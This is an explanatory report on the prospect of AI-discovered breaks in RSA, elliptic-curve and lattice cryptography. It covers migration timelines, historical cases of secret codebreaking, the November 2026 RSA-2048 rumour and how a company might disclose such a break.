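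To protect all its records, the hospital would have had to finish replacing its encryption five years ago. Records it has sent since then are already at risk, and it can't undo that. But if it finished in three years instead of eight, it would protect five more years of records.

Most signatures only have to be secure while people rely on them, so x is close to zero. In the example, the hospital would replace its signatures two years before the attack. If the attack came in five years instead, forgers would have three years to exploit the old ones. Cloudflare therefore now prioritizes signatures. It takes Google's similar emphasis as a sign that Google fears an attack as soon as 2030.

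### If AI finds a break without warning

An AI system could find an attack on RSA or elliptic curves that runs on existing computers. In Mosca's inequality, z could then be zero. All the hospital's records from the past 15 years would be exposed, along with those it sent during the next eight, a total of 23 years of records instead of 13. Forgers would also have eight years to exploit the old signatures, whereas the quantum attack in the example gave them none.

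In an emergency, the hospital might not need the full eight years. Browser makers and large websites can update their software within weeks, but owners of medical equipment, factory controls and cars often can't. If whoever found the attack kept it secret, users might not know they needed to hurry.

People outside the laboratories can follow progress in quantum computing through published estimates and experiments, though Cloudflare expects more of this progress to become secret. A mathematical discovery may give no such signs, but its finder could easily prove that it worked. Someone with a practical attack on RSA-2048 could publish the factors of the 2,048-bit challenge number, and anyone could check them by multiplication. Google needed a more elaborate proof because no existing machine can run its circuits.

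The two kinds of break could also help different attackers. Cloudflare expects the first quantum computers to be scarce and expensive, so their owners would concentrate on valuable keys, such as those that sign software updates. An attack that ran on rented chips would be available to criminals as well as states if it were cheap, but if it cost hundreds of millions of dollars per key, it would favour the same few organisations as a quantum computer.

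The replacements might fail too, because cryptographers can't test a design against an attack nobody has thought of yet. If AI found a practical attack on structured lattices, organisations that had just finished moving to the new standards would have to start again.

### Hybrids and replaceable algorithms

A hybrid combines two methods so that an attacker has to break both. In a common version, the browser and server agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then hash the two together to make the session key. The curve adds very little data.

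A hybrid protects connections if someone finds a way to break either method with ordinary computers. It would not help against a practical version of Anthropic's lattice algorithm, because an attacker with a quantum computer large enough to run it could probably break the elliptic curve too. A hybrid also does not protect traffic that someone recorded before users adopted it.

Hybrid signatures are harder to introduce. Valsorda pointed out that a draft standard lists 18 types of combined key, which programmers would have to support and explain to users. He recommended using ML-DSA alone, arguing that a second signature only helps if someone breaks ML-DSA with an ordinary computer before quantum computers arrive. When he wrote this in April, he thought researchers had gained significant confidence in structured lattices. Anthropic's results have weakened his argument a little, but the extra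 work of supporting hybrid signatures would still delay the migration.

CIRG recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations and standardising more of them, according to Biometric Update. For example, a connection could use both ML-KEM and HQC, the code-based scheme that NIST selected in 2025 as a backup. Using both would add several thousand bytes to each connection, but it should keep messages secret even if a quantum computer broke elliptic curves and a new attack broke one of the two schemes. For signatures, SLH-DSA would survive an attack that broke lattice-based schemes. A second method helps only if it is sound, and McEliece, once an obvious candidate, is now in doubt. No combination would help if all public-key encryption failed.

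Organisations can also prepare by making their encryption algorithms easy to replace, which security engineers call crypto-agility. This means keeping a list of where they use encryption and writing software so that a new method doesn't require rebuilding the whole system. According to the security company QuSecure, cited by MeriTalk, changes can take years because applications and devices often come with their own encryption code, so an organisation has to update each one separately. However, software that accepts many methods gives attackers more chances for a downgrade attack.

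Crypto-agility reduces y, the time the next change of encryption takes. If the hospital could replace its encryption in one year instead of eight, a break without warning would expose 16 years of records instead of 23. The hospital would have sent 15 years of those records before anyone knew about the attack.

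## What states did with secret codebreaking advances

Organisations can replace weak encryption only if they know it is weak. States that learned to read other people's messages have usually kept it secret, sometimes for decades. Agencies have since released some of the records, and participants have described what happened.

### Enigma and Ultra

In 1923, Winston Churchill and an official naval history revealed that Britain had read German naval codes during the First World War. Three years later, the German navy adopted Enigma, an electrical machine that scrambled each letter through a set of rotating wheels. The German army and air force later adopted it too.

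A common military version of Enigma had about 1.6 × 10^20 possible settings, or 2^67, far too many to try one by one. But the machine never turned a letter into itself. If codebreakers expected a certain 20-letter phrase in a message, they could slide it along the encrypted text and reject every position where the two had the same letter in the same place. On average, this ruled out more than half of the wrong positions. Machines then searched for settings that fitted the positions that were left. Polish mathematicians had first broken Enigma in 1932, using other weaknesses, and they shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939.

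Britain shared its decrypts with very few people. According to *GCHQ*, a history of the British signals intelligence agency, the decrypts carried the code word "Ultra" by early 1941, and the intelligence chief Stewart Menzies took senior officials on day trips to see the codebreakers at Bletchley Park. The code word covered decrypts from any high-level system, not only Enigma, according to a review released by the CIA.

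The British also limited what commanders could do with Ultra. At first they attributed the information to an invented spy called Boniface. When decrypts gave the position of a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over it before attacking, so that the ships' crews would think the aircraft had found them.

German officials investigated possible leaks several times and cleared Enigma each time. According to *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020), a post on the history blog Napoleon vs Wellington, they focused on the statistics and tested the machine under artificial conditions, never on real radio traffic. The figure of 2^67 settings was correct, but it measured only the work of an attacker who had to try every setting.

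The secret lasted until 1974, 29 years after the war, when Frederick Winterbotham, who had organised the distribution of Ultra, published *The Ultra Secret*. According to Campbell's *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*, Winterbotham broke an oath of lifelong secrecy that he himself had administered to recruits. A French officer's book had revealed much of the story a year earlier but attracted little attention. *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret* finds it astonishing how little anyone had speculated about Allied codebreaking before then. One likely reason for the long silence is that many countries went on using similar machines after the war, and Britain and the United States wanted to keep reading their messages.

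### Venona

In 1927, British ministers quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union then switched its diplomatic messages to one-time pads, which nobody can break if the sender uses each page of random numbers only once. But during the Second World War, the Soviet factory that made the pads apparently reused some pages.

A clerk first looked up each word in a codebook, then added digits from the pad without carrying. Suppose the codebook gives 3821 for one word and 9054 for another, and the pad gives 5746 for both. The encrypted words are 8567 and 4790. If a codebreaker subtracts the second from the first, digit by digit and without borrowing, she gets 4877. Subtracting 9054 from 3821 in the same way also gives 4877, because the pad digits cancel. If she correctly guesses the code for one word, she can calculate the code for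 the other.

The US Army had been storing Soviet telegrams since 1939 and began to study them in February 1943, in a project later called Venona. It was an early case of "harvest now, decrypt later". According to the NSA's *Venona Story*, analysts could eventually read 49% of the messages that the Soviet intelligence office in New York sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 1.8% of those from 1942, which contained very few duplicated pad pages. The analysts never read a message in real time. In December 1946, Meredith Gardner decrypted a two-year-old message listing scientists working on the atomic bomb.

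Gardner later told Benson (1995), who wrote a classified history of the project, that his superiors had told him to withhold his results from the navy, the CIA, GCHQ and even the people who worked for him. The army told the FBI in 1947, and the British joined by 1948. The decrypts helped the FBI identify Klaus Fuchs, Julius Rosenberg and other spies, but prosecutors never used them in court. The FBI also identified Theodore Hall, who had passed on atomic secrets, but the government never charged him, partly because it did not want to reveal its source.

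The Soviet Union found out long before the American public. William Weisband, a Soviet agent, worked in the army's Russian section from 1945. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, regularly received summaries of the translations between 1949 and 1951, before the CIA received its first official briefing in 1953. The Soviet Union couldn't take back messages the Americans had already stored, but it could warn its agents. In 1951, the diplomat Donald Maclean escaped to Moscow before the British could question him.

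Venona ended in 1980, and the NSA published the first translations in 1995.

Weisband probably did more damage to other work. By 1948, the army's codebreakers could read messages from the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. That year, the Soviet Union replaced all of these systems in rapid succession. *The SIGINT Background* (Hatch and Benson, 2000) blames Weisband and calls this perhaps the most significant intelligence loss in US history. Spartacus Educational's *Venona Project* quotes a February 1948 Soviet memorandum that credits him with supplying a large amount of very valuable material over a year.

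The Americans did not race to catch up. In April 1949, the board in charge of US codebreaking asked for $22 million and 1,410 more civilian staff, as Hatch and Benson report. The secretary of defense sent the request back, then refused a smaller one because of the budget. Officials approved 1,253 new posts only in August 1950, after the Korean War started.

### GCHQ's early invention of public-key encryption

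GCHQ's secret invention was a way to protect messages rather than read them, but it shows how long a state can stay ahead of open research in mathematics. In the 1960s, James Ellis at GCHQ was looking for a way to spare the armed forces from distributing huge numbers of secret keys. He had assumed that secret communication required a shared secret.

An American report from 1944 changed Ellis's mind. He writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the report proposed having the person receiving a telephone call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, and the caller wouldn't need to know anything secret. Ellis realised in bed one night that something similar should be possible for written messages.

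Ellis's proof used three enormous public tables. The receiver picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result. The sender looks up that result together with the message in the second table and sends back what she finds. The receiver uses the third table and the secret number to recover the message. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper can't work backwards. Ellis circulated the idea within GCHQ in 1970, but nobody could have built large enough tables.

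In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks replaced the tables with arithmetic. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes essentially the RSA method, except that the sender raises the message to the power n, which would be 3233 instead of 17 with the small RSA key used earlier. Two months later, in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974), Malcolm Williamson described a way to send messages by raising them to secret powers. He warned that the system was secure only while nobody found a good algorithm for attacking it. He then found the simpler key-agreement method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976.

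GCHQ's lead over open research was therefore about six years for the general idea and three and a half for RSA. GCHQ made little use of this lead. In December 1977, Ellis wrote that his colleagues were only then considering applications, and that many feared impostors could exploit the method. Diffie and Hellman had already proposed digital signatures, which help prevent this. Ellis also admits that GCHQ had not anticipated the first public-key scheme based on the knapsack problem, which turned out to be weak.

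GCHQ kept secret until 1997 that it had discovered public-key encryption first. By then RSA had been public for two decades, and GCHQ's being first was the only secret left to protect. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, reported that experts accepted the claims, and *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reported that Diffie did too. Nobody had raced GCHQ, because nobody outside knew about its work. The American researchers worked on the problem for their own reasons.

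### A secret attack used to strengthen DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the main US symmetric cipher from 1977 until AES replaced it. IBM designed it with advice from the NSA. The designers published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for their choices, and many people suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in it.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) reveals that Coppersmith's team at IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team agreed to keep its design criteria secret, because anyone who read them could have worked out the technique and used it against many other ciphers.

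Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages as they are encrypted. For example, the bits 1011 and 0110 differ in the first, second and fourth positions. Combining each with the key 1100 flips the bits where the key has a 1, giving 0111 and 1010. These differ in the same three positions, so an attacker who knows how the messages differ also knows how the results differ, without knowing the key.

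Next, the cipher replaces the bits using S-boxes, as AES does. If an S-box were perfectly even, each input difference would produce each possible output difference for two of the 32 pairs of inputs with that difference. In one DES S-box, a certain input difference produces the same output difference for eight pairs. An attacker who chains enough of these likely steps together can test guesses about parts of the key.

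Coppersmith's team designed each S-box so that a given pattern of differences would hold for at most eight of 32 input pairs, or one in four. They also arranged the connections so that a pattern running through 12 rounds involves about 19 S-boxes, so at most about one pair of messages in 4^19, or 275 billion, follows it. The published differential attack that Coppersmith discusses needed the device holding the key to encrypt about 2^47 chosen messages, which is more than a million gigabytes of data.

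Open researchers needed about 16 years to catch up. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began studying the technique in 1988 and published it from 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, they note that the designers of later ciphers had relied on ad hoc arguments. This was one drawback of the secrecy. The Japanese company NTT published the FEAL cipher in the 1980s, and from 1988 researchers attacked it with early forms of the same technique.

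Coppersmith's account shows that the NSA understood how valuable differential cryptanalysis was. It does not establish the common claim that the agency knew of the technique before IBM did.

DES resisted a clever attack that any state might discover, but the NSA also tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56, which left DES open to an attacker who could try keys one after another. Few could afford to do this in the 1970s. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key this way in 56 hours.

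### Flame

In May 2012, security researchers announced that they had found Flame, a program that had spied on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It could spread by posing as a Windows update, with a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft.

A signature covers only a certificate's hash. An attacker who can make two certificates with the same hash can therefore have the harmless one signed and copy the signature to the other. Researchers showed in 2004 that the hash function MD5 allowed such collisions, and in 2008 another team used one to forge a certificate authority's credentials. Microsoft still used MD5 in an automatic licensing service. Flame's makers got a signature from this service and copied it to their own certificate.

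Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer who had worked on the 2008 forgery, examined the certificate and found traces of an unpublished collision attack. Its makers had used it by February 2010, so they kept it secret for at least two years. The published method could also produce such forgeries, so they had not needed a breakthrough. The *Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together, but neither government confirmed this.

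The operators used the forgery sparingly. The security company Kaspersky estimated that Flame had infected about a thousand computers, though a fake Windows update could in principle have reached far more. After Flame was discovered, the operators sent some of the infected machines a command to delete it. Microsoft withdrew the affected certificates within days.

### Weakening encryption on purpose

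A state that can't break an encryption method may be able to sell a weak one or get it adopted as a standard. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, and its engineers rigged many of them. The CIA kept its share until 2018. Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006, relied on two points on an elliptic curve. Whoever chose the points could know how many steps led from one to the other, and so predict the "random" numbers from which programs make keys. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possible backdoor in 2007, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted it. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, but in 2012 intruders had already replaced one of the points in Juniper Networks firewalls with their own, which probably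 let them read the traffic. Rivals can't take over a purely mathematical attack in this way, but they can discover it for themselves.

### Whether rivals raced

In all five cases, the states that held the secret hid what they knew and used it sparingly, or in ways that did not reveal it. This left rivals with little reason to race.

| Case | Who held the secret | When others learned of it | What the others did |
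| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultra | Britain and its allies | Publicly in 1974 | Germany strengthened Enigma but kept using it |
| Venona | United States and Britain | Soviet agents from about 1945, the public in 1995 | The Soviet Union warned its agents |
| Public-key encryption | GCHQ | Open researchers invented it again in 1976 and 1977 | They published it |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | Open researchers published it from 1990 | They designed ciphers to resist it |
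| Flame's collision attack | Reportedly the United States and Israel | 2012 | Microsoft withdrew the certificates |

These five cases are a small sample and include only secrets that eventually came out. A race between two states that both kept quiet might not appear in any public record. States also spent heavily on codebreaking throughout the Cold War without waiting for proof that a rival had succeeded.

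Rivals sometimes acted on suspicion alone. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, suspected that the Allies were reading his messages, even though the inquiries had cleared Enigma. Partly for this reason, the submarines began using an Enigma with a fourth wheel in February 1942, and Bletchley Park could read almost none of their messages for the next ten months. The Soviet changes of 1948 may be another example. Benson cites a study from that October in which the US Navy found no clear evidence of a leak and considered the changes reasonable security precautions. According to a senior codebreaker, an army inquiry also concluded that Soviet staff had noticed the weakness themselves, although he and others still believed there was a spy.

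The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines because they distrusted the company's Western connections. Argentina became suspicious during the 1982 Falklands War but kept buying after a company representative persuaded officials that only an older device was vulnerable. Google and Mozilla may also have been acting on suspicion when they announced their move away from the P-256 curve in December 2026.

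Most of these responses were defensive. A state that suspects a rival can read its messages can change its encryption without knowing how the attack works. To gain the same ability, it would have to discover the attack on its own, and that would not protect its messages.

Iran is only a partial exception, because it copied a destructive program rather than a cryptographic attack. Investigators found Flame while looking into an attack that had erased data in Iran's oil industry in April 2012. Four months later, a similar attack wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. An NSA memo leaked by Snowden attributed the Aramco attack to Iran and said the country had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others".

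Quantum computing comes closer to a codebreaking race, because Shor published his algorithm and every state knows what a large enough quantum computer could do. Other documents from Snowden, reported in 2014, showed that the NSA was trying to build such a machine as part of an $80 million research programme and compared its progress with that of European laboratories. How closely a secret break found by AI would resemble this case, and whether it could start an arms race, depend partly on how much rivals learn about it.

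### Whether a company's discovery would have to be disclosed

The United States uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to report a security flaw or keep it for spying. The White House published its charter in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw that isn't public submits it, with a recommendation, to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies then have five working days to say whether they agree. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include Commerce, Treasury and State as well as the CIA and the Department of Defense.

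The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it and how useful the flaw would be for intelligence. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, and the board must reconsider each flaw it keeps secret every year. Secrecy can still lead to serious harm. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the program that exploited it. In May 2017, criminals or North Korean agents used the stolen program to spread WannaCry, which locked computers in hospitals and companies around the world.

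It's unclear how well this process would work for a mathematical attack. The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components, which describes a programming error better than a new way to factor numbers. But it also requires agencies that find a weakness in an NSA-approved cryptographic function to report it to the NSA, which must then submit it to the process. A practical attack on 3,072-bit RSA or ML-KEM would probably fall under this requirement.

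Disclosing an attack on RSA would also be harder to time. Microsoft had corrected the Windows flaw before the thieves published the program, but users would need years to replace their encryption, and if the NSA published an attack, every rival could use it in the meantime. The agency could instead recommend stronger methods without explaining why, as it did with DES. Its guidance of 2 December 2026 would look much the same whether the agency knew of such an attack or was only being careful.

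The process applies to government agencies, so a company that found an attack would not have to submit it. If the company told the NSA about the attack, the agency might have to submit it. However, the charter allows exceptions for agreements with private partners, so a confidentiality agreement could keep the attack out of the process.

AI Frontiers suggests that a company that found public-key encryption to be broken might be "sworn to secrecy". The US government has limited power to impose such secrecy. US law treats certain nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment somebody produces it, but no similar law covers mathematics. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the patent office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that the computer scientist George Davida had tried to patent, then lifted it within months after protests. Such orders apply only to patent applications, and a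 company can publish a paper without applying for a patent. The government might try to use export rules or its contracts with the company, but in most cases it would need the company's cooperation.

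## The false report that RSA-2048 had been broken

In late November 2026, a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048 and was keeping the method secret. Nobody produced any evidence. The result Anthropic published on 30 November was the quantum algorithm for structured lattices, which doesn't affect RSA.

### From private drafts to a public rumour

The rumours began on X around 15 November, according to Alex Thorn, head of research at the cryptocurrency company Galaxy Digital, cited in NDTV Profit's *Has AI Lab Cracked 2048-Bit RSA Encryption?* (2026). Khaama Press' *Elon Musk Raises Fears of AI Breaking RSA-2048 Encryption* says they were first about the cryptography behind cryptocurrencies and only later about RSA. On 16 November, Anthropic sent its lattice results to several cryptographers who later joined CIRG. If Thorn's date is right, the rumours were already circulating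 by then, so they did not start with these cryptographers.

MIT held a cryptography workshop that month with a session called "Understanding the Anthropic results". A satirical blog post, therandomarchivist's *So Much for the Special Character*, dates it to 17 November, while Reuters says only that it took place earlier in the month.

The rumours became more credible when Scott Aaronson discussed them on his blog. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that on 24 November he mentioned many rumours of a fast factoring method at OpenAI, Anthropic or both. He later added that he was almost sure only of something far weaker. On 25 November he wrote that he was "virtually certain" the companies were holding back cryptographic "bombshells", and that some of the new algorithms would break systems in use. He was much less sure what the findings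 were.

Two days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not put any deployed system in imminent danger. He had also heard rumours of more dangerous breaks, which he could not confirm but took seriously because earlier rumours about the companies' mathematics had proved correct.

Others passed on the rumours without this distinction. Charles Guillemet, the technology chief of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, had heard of breakthroughs in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE, according to CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’*. The Ring-LWE rumour resembles the paper that Anthropic published. Nobody has substantiated the other two, but OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed unnamed weaknesses on 5 December, so either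 rumour may have had some basis.

### The last two days

CIRG launched its website on Sunday 29 November. Its members include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, and Metz reports that they started the group as the rumours escalated. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that the group offered to advise "on how to disclose a break" and listed its first statement as forthcoming. Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had factored RSA-896, posted a link to the site, which many people took as a hint. The Tech Portal reports that he then explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement. Hours after Weis's first post, an organiser of the MIT workshop renamed the Anthropic session "Discussion", which added to the speculation, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times.

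The same day, the app developer Franz Bruckhoff wrote on X about rumours that an AI company had cracked RSA-2048. He advised people to replace the RSA keys they use to log in to remote computers. Elon Musk replied, "I've heard this from a few people," but didn't name the company or offer any evidence.

On Monday, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told Reuters that its cryptographers were reviewing the claim "intensively" and that it would say no more until they had finished (Hindustan Times, *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked*, 2026). The statement does not show that the agency believed the rumour. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan called some of the online claims exaggerated or incorrect.

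Hours before Anthropic published, US House Democrats James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked the chairman of the Homeland Security Committee to arrange a classified briefing. MeriTalk reports that they wanted to hear from Anthropic, OpenAI, NIST, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the office that oversees US intelligence. They asked whether AI models could break encryption and what resources federal agencies would need to protect themselves.

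By then the paper's title was public. Someone who had seen the paper had posted a hash of its title so they could later prove they had known it. Aaronson and thezvi attribute the hash to Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, while Freedom Bunker quotes a post by Nadim Kobeissi, so both may have posted one. Michael Debono used AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. A computer that tries a billion titles per second can check a trillion in 17 minutes. Adding a long random number to the title before hashing it would have prevented this. In thezvi's timeline, Debono posted the title at 7:10 on Monday morning and Anthropic announced the papers at about six that evening. In the hours between, anyone who understood the title could explain that the result concerned lattices and quantum computers.

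Metz reports that Anthropic's shares, which had recently begun trading, rose 15% amid the rumours. Investors may have taken a possible break as a sign of Claude's ability, but both companies had also just published major mathematical results. Reports of alarm inside other companies are second-hand. The Tech Portal relays CNN's report that some experts blamed a lack of information for panic in boardrooms, but names no company that acted on the rumour.

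### Whether Anthropic should have spoken sooner

The Block reports that on 1 December Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Aaronson didn't understand why the company hadn't released the paper once the rumours started, since it posed no imminent threat. Elliot Glazer, quoted by thezvi, blamed Anthropic, and everyone else who had kept the secret, for causing unnecessary panic.

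Anthropic did not address the rumours in its announcement. The company said it had given drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. CIRG welcomed such research "with responsible disclosure of the results" but did not comment on the timing.

There were good reasons for a private review. On 16 November, the outside cryptographers had yet to estimate what computing resources the attack would need at real key sizes. If they had found that it needed only slightly more than a future quantum computer could provide, organisations would have had to reconsider a migration already under way. The machine-checked proofs made an outright error less likely.

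These reasons support two weeks of review, but they don't explain why Anthropic couldn't say which problem the paper concerned. By 27 November, Aaronson knew that the result would not endanger deployed systems. Anthropic could have said that it was about to publish a theoretical quantum attack on lattices, with no bearing on RSA, and this would have given attackers almost no information.

Anthropic's other findings may have made such a statement harder. Thezvi argues that critics saw this paper was harmless and wrongly assumed that nothing else was going on. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that people use now. Neither company has said when it found them, but US agencies knew of such discoveries by 2 December. If Anthropic knew about its own by the last weekend of November, it could truthfully have said that the lattice paper was harmless, but not that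 it had found nothing affecting current systems. Reporters would have asked why it said only the first. Even so, it could have reassured people about the paper and declined to discuss anything else, much as it did on 30 November, when its announcement described only the published results.

### Whom a company should tell about a practical break

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker and allow about 90 days for a fix before they publish. *AI LABS MAY ALREADY KNOW HOW TO BREAK THE ENCRYPTION*, by seemorerocks, quotes a video in which Aaronson says that after a break of RSA or Bitcoin "the parties to notify are the entire world". Researchers could not tell the entire world in confidence, and most organisations would need years to replace RSA.

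But a company could keep the method itself secret for longer than the details of a software flaw, which programmers usually need in order to repair it. Nobody can repair RSA against a fast factoring method, so its users only need to know which key sizes are broken and roughly how much an attack costs. Only the few people who check the attack need to see how it works.

A sensible order would be to start with those people, then inform organisations that can protect many users quickly, and then tell everyone else.

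| Whom to tell | What they could do | What they would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few outside cryptographers | Check the attack and estimate its cost | The method |
| Makers of browsers and operating systems, certificate authorities, large cloud companies | Prepare updates and sign them with another method | Proof that the attack works |
| Government cybersecurity agencies, in several countries | Protect their own systems and warn operators of power grids, banks and hospitals | The same proof |
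| The public | Replace RSA and stop sending long-lived secrets with it | The same proof, and instructions |

The company should tell the second and third groups at about the same time. If it told only its own government, that government could use the break against other countries while their systems were still exposed. Telling several governments would make this harder, but each could then have its own mathematicians look for the method. A US company would also face pressure to inform Washington first. In the lattice case, the US government is the only government Anthropic named as having received a draft.

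The response of 2 December followed part of this order. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies involved, then brought in cloud providers, chip makers and operators of critical infrastructure. They told the public that some cryptography in use was affected, but not which. This gave attackers little help, but an ordinary hospital or bank could not tell what to replace first.

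The preparation would have to be short, because each person who knows adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose that each has a 1% chance per week of leaking the secret. With 30 people, there would be a 55% chance of keeping it for two weeks, but only a 9% chance of keeping it for eight. With five people, the chance of keeping it for eight weeks would be 67%. The 1% rate is only an illustration, but the comparison shows why the group should be small until the updates are almost ready.

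Another company could find the same attack. On one day in November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of a conjecture that had been open since 1979. Three groups attacked HAWK within weeks of one another. A company with a practical break therefore can't assume that silence will protect users for the years a full migration takes. A reasonable plan would be to spend a few weeks on the updates that browser makers and large websites can install quickly, then announce the break. Owners of systems that take longer to update would still be exposed, but they could disconnect the most important ones.

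### Proving the break without revealing the method

Publishing the factors of the RSA-2048 challenge number would prove that the company had factored it and would not reveal its method. But the factors wouldn't show how much time or money the company had needed, and it might have spent a year and a billion dollars on that one number.

Several independent cryptographers could test the attack's speed by each making a new RSA-2048 key and sending the company only the public part. The company could not have factored the new keys in advance, so returning all the factors within a day would show that the attack was fast. The cryptographers would have to be trustworthy, because one who secretly shared the factors with the company could help it fake part of the demonstration.

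A demonstration on an elliptic curve would avoid this problem. A public procedure could hash the day's newspaper headlines to choose a point on the curve, so that nobody knew beforehand how many steps led to it from the starting point G. On the small curve with 19 steps, if the procedure chose (3, 16), the company would answer 15. Anyone could check that answer by calculating 15G.

Attackers would still learn from such demonstrations that a fast method exists, which might persuade them to spend far more on looking for it. If the company factored 2,048-bit numbers in an hour but refused to try 4,096-bit ones, attackers could guess how quickly its method slows down as the numbers get longer. Showing the proof only to software makers and governments at first would delay this. To establish that it was first, the company could add a long random number to its paper and publish a hash of the result,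 which would avoid the mistake that gave away Anthropic's title. If the attack needed a quantum computer, the company would have to use a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did for its elliptic-curve circuits.

### If word leaks

The company should write its announcement before it tells anyone outside, so that it can publish within hours if a rumour spreads. If the rumour exaggerates a harmless result, the company should say which methods are affected and publish the paper as soon as the reviewers agree. A listed company may have little choice but to respond, since the New York Stock Exchange, for example, expects companies to respond promptly when rumours suggest that inside information has leaked.

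If the rumour were true, attackers would know where to look before most users knew what to replace. The company would do better to confirm the break and release whatever updates were ready, even if many were not. CBS News points out that thieves might steal codebreaking algorithms from the AI companies. If somebody stole the method for breaking RSA, software makers would have to turn off RSA wherever they could, although this would cut off some older devices.

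### Why outsiders can't rule out a secret break

A company can demonstrate a practical break but can't prove that it lacks one. After the lattice papers appeared, outsiders still could not tell whether an RSA break also existed. An eavesdropper who decrypts recorded traffic leaves no trace on the sender's or receiver's computer. Forged signatures can leave evidence, as Flame's did, but an attacker who uses them sparingly may avoid discovery for years.

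Denials help only if people trust whoever makes them. On 4 December, according to thezvi, the investor Martin Shkreli claimed there was a proof of P = BQP, which would mean ordinary computers could factor large numbers in polynomial time. Mark Chen of OpenAI denied it. If a company denies false rumours one by one, people will notice when it doesn't deny the next one. A company that never comments avoids this problem, but it leaves every false rumour uncorrected, as Anthropic did in November.

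Some observers treated OpenAI's silence on cryptography as evidence of a break. The newsletter SemiAnalysis, which Reuters quotes, called it ominous that OpenAI's recent mathematical results included nothing on the subject. Aaronson thought the omission was no accident. But OpenAI might also have withheld ordinary results for review, or found nothing worth publishing. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 2% chance that a company has a practical break, and that it would publish nothing on cryptography 95% of the time if it had one and 50% of the time if it didn't. The silence should raise her estimate to 3.7%, which is hardly enough to show that a break exists.

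Even a small chance that RSA-2048 had been broken could matter a great deal to a foreign government. The BSI could study published papers and question cryptographers, but it had no way to search an American company's computers. A rival of the United States would have even less reason to accept a denial from an American company or agency, because a company or agency that was secretly using a break would also deny it. An inspection wouldn't settle the question either, because a new factoring method might fit on a few pages and be easy to hide.

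## How a secret break could start an arms race

A government that suspects a rival of reading its messages can replace its encryption, as governments have often done in the past. A secret break would lead to an arms race in AI only if the government also decided that it needed more powerful AI, and needed it soon. That outcome depends on five steps:

1. A state or company has a practical break.
2. Its rivals learn of the break or suspect it.
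3. They expect a lasting loss.
4. They believe that more capable AI would help them make up for the loss.
5. They cut precautions to build that AI faster.

### Evidence for each step

There is no public evidence that anyone has a practical break, although OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed weaknesses that they won't describe. But an arms race could start even if no one has a break, because a false suspicion that someone does can have the same effect as a correct one.

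The November 2026 rumour about RSA-2048 shows how easily suspicion can arise. Germany's cybersecurity agency reviewed the claim, and two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing, but neither response involved building more AI.

It is less clear how much a state would lose. Lindsay (2020), a political scientist, writes that a mature quantum computer would threaten the confidentiality, integrity and availability of everything on computer networks. He is more sceptical in *Demystifying the Quantum Threat* (2020), where he points out that spies who can decrypt messages still have to analyse a vast number of them and get useful conclusions to decision makers in time. Spies would face the same problem if AI found the break. The loss would also shrink as the victim replaced its encryption, though the rival could still read what it had already stored.

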